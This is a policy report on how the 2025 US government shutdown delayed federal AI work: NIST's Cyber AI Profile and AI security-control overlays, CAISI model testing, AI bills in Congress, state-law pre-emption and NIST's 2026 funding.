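| End of comments on the exports program | 28 November 2025 | 13 December 2025 | 15 days | Requests from industry, according to Commerce |
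| Call for export proposals | No fixed date | 1 April 2026 | 162 days after launch | None |
| First export packages chosen | About 19 September 2026, under ITA's own targets | 16 November 2026 | About 8 weeks | None |
| OMB guidance on buying language models | 20 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 21 days | None |
| NSF review panels | Various dates from 1 October 2025 | Expected to restart 4–11 December 2025 | Up to about 10 weeks; some not rescheduled | The shutdown, according to NSF |

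## What resumed after 12 November, in the agencies and in Congress?

NIST resumed full operations within two days of the law that ended the shutdown. One of its first acts was to extend the comment period on a draft of Special Publication 800-172, which sets security requirements for outside organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. NIST had released the draft on 29 September, two days before the lapse. *NIST extends comment period for CUI publication to January* (Friedman, 2025) reports that the extension was for two months and links it to the shutdown. The draft is not about AI, and NIST's announcements about its AI guidance that winter don't mention the shutdown.

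Other science agencies had longer queues. The National Science Foundation had more than 300 grant-review meetings to reschedule, according to the Federation of American Scientists' November 2025 policy newsletter, *Gil on the Hill*. PYMNTS, a business news outlet, reported in a roundup of the reopening that the shutdown had disrupted Commerce's work on the AI Action Plan and delayed its executive orders. Commerce had already met its October deadline for launching the exports program, so the report seems to apply more to the program's later steps, or to tasks without a deadline, such as financial support for data centres.

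### The Cyber AI Profile

On 16 December, NIST published a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025). The draft applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing digital risks, to securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. For each item in the framework, it lists points specific to AI and proposes a priority from 1 to 3. NIST held a workshop on the draft on 14 January and accepted public comments until 30 January.

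A July roadmap (NIST, 2025) had already included a preliminary draft as a separate step before the formal public draft, so the December document was a planned stage rather than a result of time lost to the shutdown.

Whether the draft was late depends on which forecast one uses. *NIST Working on New Framework to Address AI-Enabled Cyberthreats* (Smith, 2025) reported in May 2025 that NIST expected to release the profile within six months, or by early November. In June, NIST researcher Martin Stanley estimated that it would take nine months to a year, with at least two more chances for the public to contribute, according to *NIST to Release New AI Cybersecurity Guidance as Federal Use Expands* (GovCIO Media & Research, 2025). That put the release between March and June 2026, so a preliminary draft in December was not late.

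The profile later fell behind that schedule. In May 2026, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages a security group at NIST, expected a draft "sometime this summer", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

### The AI security controls

NIST's second project was more clearly delayed. It is a set of "overlays" for Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for information systems. Each overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system, and NIST plans them for generative AI, predictive AI, AI agents and AI developers. On a project page that appears to predate the shutdown, NIST aimed to publish the first public draft "in early FY26", the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2025, and to hold a workshop in that year's first quarter. In August, Waters (2025), in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI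 Systems*, said only that both were due sometime in the fiscal year.

The workshop took place on 14 January, two weeks after the quarter ended. NIST gave no reason for the delay, but the shutdown, which took up 43 of the quarter's 92 days, could easily explain it.

Participants got an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI instead of a public draft. It uses two examples, software that forecasts equipment failures and software that screens job applicants. Under the "least privilege" control, for instance, an organisation would give each user, service and model only the access it needs to do its job. In the outline, NIST (2026) moved the first public drafts to the third quarter of the fiscal year, April to June 2026, and planned to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

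By May, Pillitteri expected the predictive AI draft in the summer. NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026 to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name, but the page still listed no public draft. Fiscal year 2026 had ended by then, so NIST had missed even the looser target. The draft was about a year late, and the six-week shutdown can explain only a small part of that delay.

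### CAISI's tests

CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in December, and on 8 January it issued a request for information on the security of AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. Its count of model tests is better evidence about the shutdown itself. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, a presentation by Pillitteri and Vassilev from September 2025, lists 10 voluntary national security tests that the centre had run on models before their release. The slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) give 14 and add three models to the list: OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

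OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November, the last day of the shutdown. Any test before release must therefore have taken place during the shutdown or in the last days of September. The timing is the best available sign that some CAISI staff kept testing models during the shutdown, as Commerce's contingency plan allowed. It doesn't show how many did so or who paid for the work.

### What Congress lost

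Three pieces of AI legislation had stalled in the shutdown, according to Nextgov/FCW's October article *Shutdown could delay Congress ‘getting serious’ about AI policy*. One was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which contained rules on how the armed forces adopt and buy AI. Another was a proposal by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas for an AI "sandbox", in which companies could test products under relaxed federal rules. The third was a proposal by Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri for a federal programme to evaluate the risks of advanced AI.

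Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the delay would leave AI policy to the states. He argued that without a national law, Democratic governors would in effect regulate AI for the whole country, using ideas from the Biden administration that Trump had tried to undo. He said companies would face rules that varied from state to state, and the AI Action Plan would become "a meaningless exercise" unless Congress asserted its authority over interstate commerce in AI.

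Craig Albright, a lobbyist for the Business Software Alliance, did not expect a surge of AI legislation after the government reopened. He predicted that the defence bill would take up most of Congress's attention, though he thought a normal schedule would let the Senate Commerce Committee and others do more work on the issue.

The defence bill advanced during the shutdown. Senators can vote during a lapse in appropriations, and Nextgov/FCW reported a deal to consider 17 amendments and a package of about 50 uncontroversial measures. The Senate passed its version on 9 October, in the second week of the shutdown. The House lost more working time, holding no votes between 19 September and 12 November, but it had passed its version before the lapse. Trump signed the final act on 18 December, five days earlier in the year than Biden had signed the previous one. The act directs the Pentagon to develop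 a new AI security requirement. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity*, the law firm Crowell & Moring said it expected the Pentagon to consider NIST's guidance, including the Cyber AI Profile, when writing the requirement.

Cruz and Hawley had introduced their bills only in September, so both were at an early stage when the shutdown began. Neither appears to have become law since. In March 2026 the White House was still asking Congress to expand AI sandboxes. The six-week shutdown is unlikely to explain the lack of progress, since Congress had many months of ordinary business afterwards in which to take up either bill.

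### The White House turns to state AI laws

In July 2025, well before the shutdown, the Senate voted 99–1 against a plan to use federal funding to discourage state AI laws, a setback for the national framework Thierer wanted. According to the Federation of American Scientists, all 50 states introduced AI legislation in 2025, and 38 of them adopted about 100 measures. After the government reopened, Republican leaders tried to add pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, to the defence act, but it was not in the final text.

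Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December, set two tasks for Commerce, each with a 90-day deadline that fell on 11 March 2026:

- Publish an evaluation of state AI laws, identifying those that the administration considers too burdensome and those that the Justice Department should consider challenging in court.
- Set out when states with such laws would lose access to certain leftover money from a federal broadband programme.

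These deadlines ran through the same months in which ITA was preparing its call for export proposals.

The Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 solely to challenge state AI laws. The order that called for the task force also called for a proposal to Congress. In March the administration published a National Policy Framework, which would pre-empt some state AI laws but leave states their powers over matters such as child protection, zoning and their own purchasing. In late August the Wilson Center still described the framework as a request for Congress to act.

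Thierer was right that Congress would not settle pre-emption soon, but Albright's more modest forecast has proved more accurate. The Senate had rejected one version of pre-emption by 98 votes while the government was open, so it was unlikely to have passed another in October even without the shutdown.

The White House launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November, twelve days after the reopening, to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy leads it. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that data from NIST, the National Science Foundation and other agencies would help advance the mission over two to three years. This added to the work NIST already had from the AI Action Plan.

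### Money for NIST in 2026

The Commerce Department reopened on stopgap funding at the previous year's level. The Federation of American Scientists argued that such funding made it almost impossible for agencies to plan and amounted to a cut after inflation.

Commerce got its full-year funding on 23 January 2026, when Trump signed a package of three appropriations bills. As a result, neither of that year's two shutdowns affected NIST or CAISI. The first, from 31 January to 3 February, affected only the parts of the government that still lacked full-year funding, including the Office of Management and Budget. The second began on 14 February and affected only the Department of Homeland Security. It lasted 76 days, breaking the record set by the 2025 shutdown.

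In a March briefing, NIST (2026) set out what it had received, in millions of dollars:

| | Fiscal 2025 | President's request for 2026 | Enacted for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's own facilities | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 |
| Outside projects chosen by Congress | 0 | 0 | 663.2 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 831.9 | 1,847.1 |

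The total rose by 60 per cent, but nearly all of the increase was for earmarks, which are projects at other institutions that members of Congress had picked. NIST's own research budget fell by $13.25 million, or about 1.5 per cent, but was still $137 million more than Trump had asked for. Congress also kept the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which the October layoffs had hit, at $175 million.

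NIST planned to protect spending on standards for emerging technologies and on cybersecurity, and to spread the cut over its other work. The briefing gives no separate amount for CAISI, so it is unclear whether the centre's budget changed much from the $10 million a year mentioned in the previous spring's coalition letter.

CAISI continued to take on work. In May 2026, Commerce announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models at the centre. The announcement then disappeared from the department's website. Washington Technology cited a Washington Post report that attributed this to sensitivities within the White House. This difficulty, at least, was political and unrelated to a lack of appropriations.

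### The January hearing

At a House Science subcommittee hearing on the AI Action Plan on 14 January 2026, Democrats complained mainly about staff losses, especially the mass dismissals of 2025 by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team. Nobody in Government Executive's account of the hearing, *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026), blames the shutdown for the state of the agencies.

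Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia asked Kratsios how the government could dismiss technologists and then recruit new ones through the US Tech Force. Under the scheme, companies such as Oracle, Meta and Palantir in effect lend employees to agencies for a limited term and guarantee them a job afterwards. Kratsios agreed that the government needed technical talent, but called the dismissals and the recruitment "separate issues". His reply did not address the worry behind the question, that people who had seen colleagues dismissed would be nervous about working for the government.

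Haley Stevens of Michigan said the proposed $325 million cut to NIST would eliminate about 500 jobs and hinder the agency's AI work. Kratsios replied that the administration had kept its proposed funding for AI steady even as it tried to shrink the overall budget. By then Congress was close to rejecting the cut. The House had passed the bill containing NIST's funding six days earlier, by 397 votes to 28, and the Senate approved it the day after the hearing.

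Not all the Democrats were critical. Don Beyer of Virginia welcomed the administration's continued support for NIST and CAISI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, praised the plan for assigning CAISI to evaluate advanced models, and said Congress had to "step up to the plate" and work with the executive branch.

### The plan after one year

By the time the Wilson Center audited the AI Action Plan in August 2026, the shutdown had dropped out of the story. The audit sorts the plan's 103 recommendations by what the public record shows:

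| Status on 27 August 2026 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Public administrative output completed | 7 |
| Partially implemented | 54 |
| Work in progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

The audit does not mention the shutdown. It found the most progress where an agency could meet a recommendation by issuing a document, and the least where the work depended on construction, appropriations, coordination between agencies, or deals with companies and foreign governments. It attributes the slow progress on data centres and power lines to the general difficulty of building infrastructure in the United States. Model evaluation was among the more advanced areas. CAISI had by then published evaluations of two more Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment of a third, Kimi K3, with Britain's AI Security Institute.

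The audit records how far each task had progressed nine months after the government reopened, not when each step was due. It was not designed to detect a delay of a few weeks, so it counts a document that came out three weeks late the same as one that came out on time.
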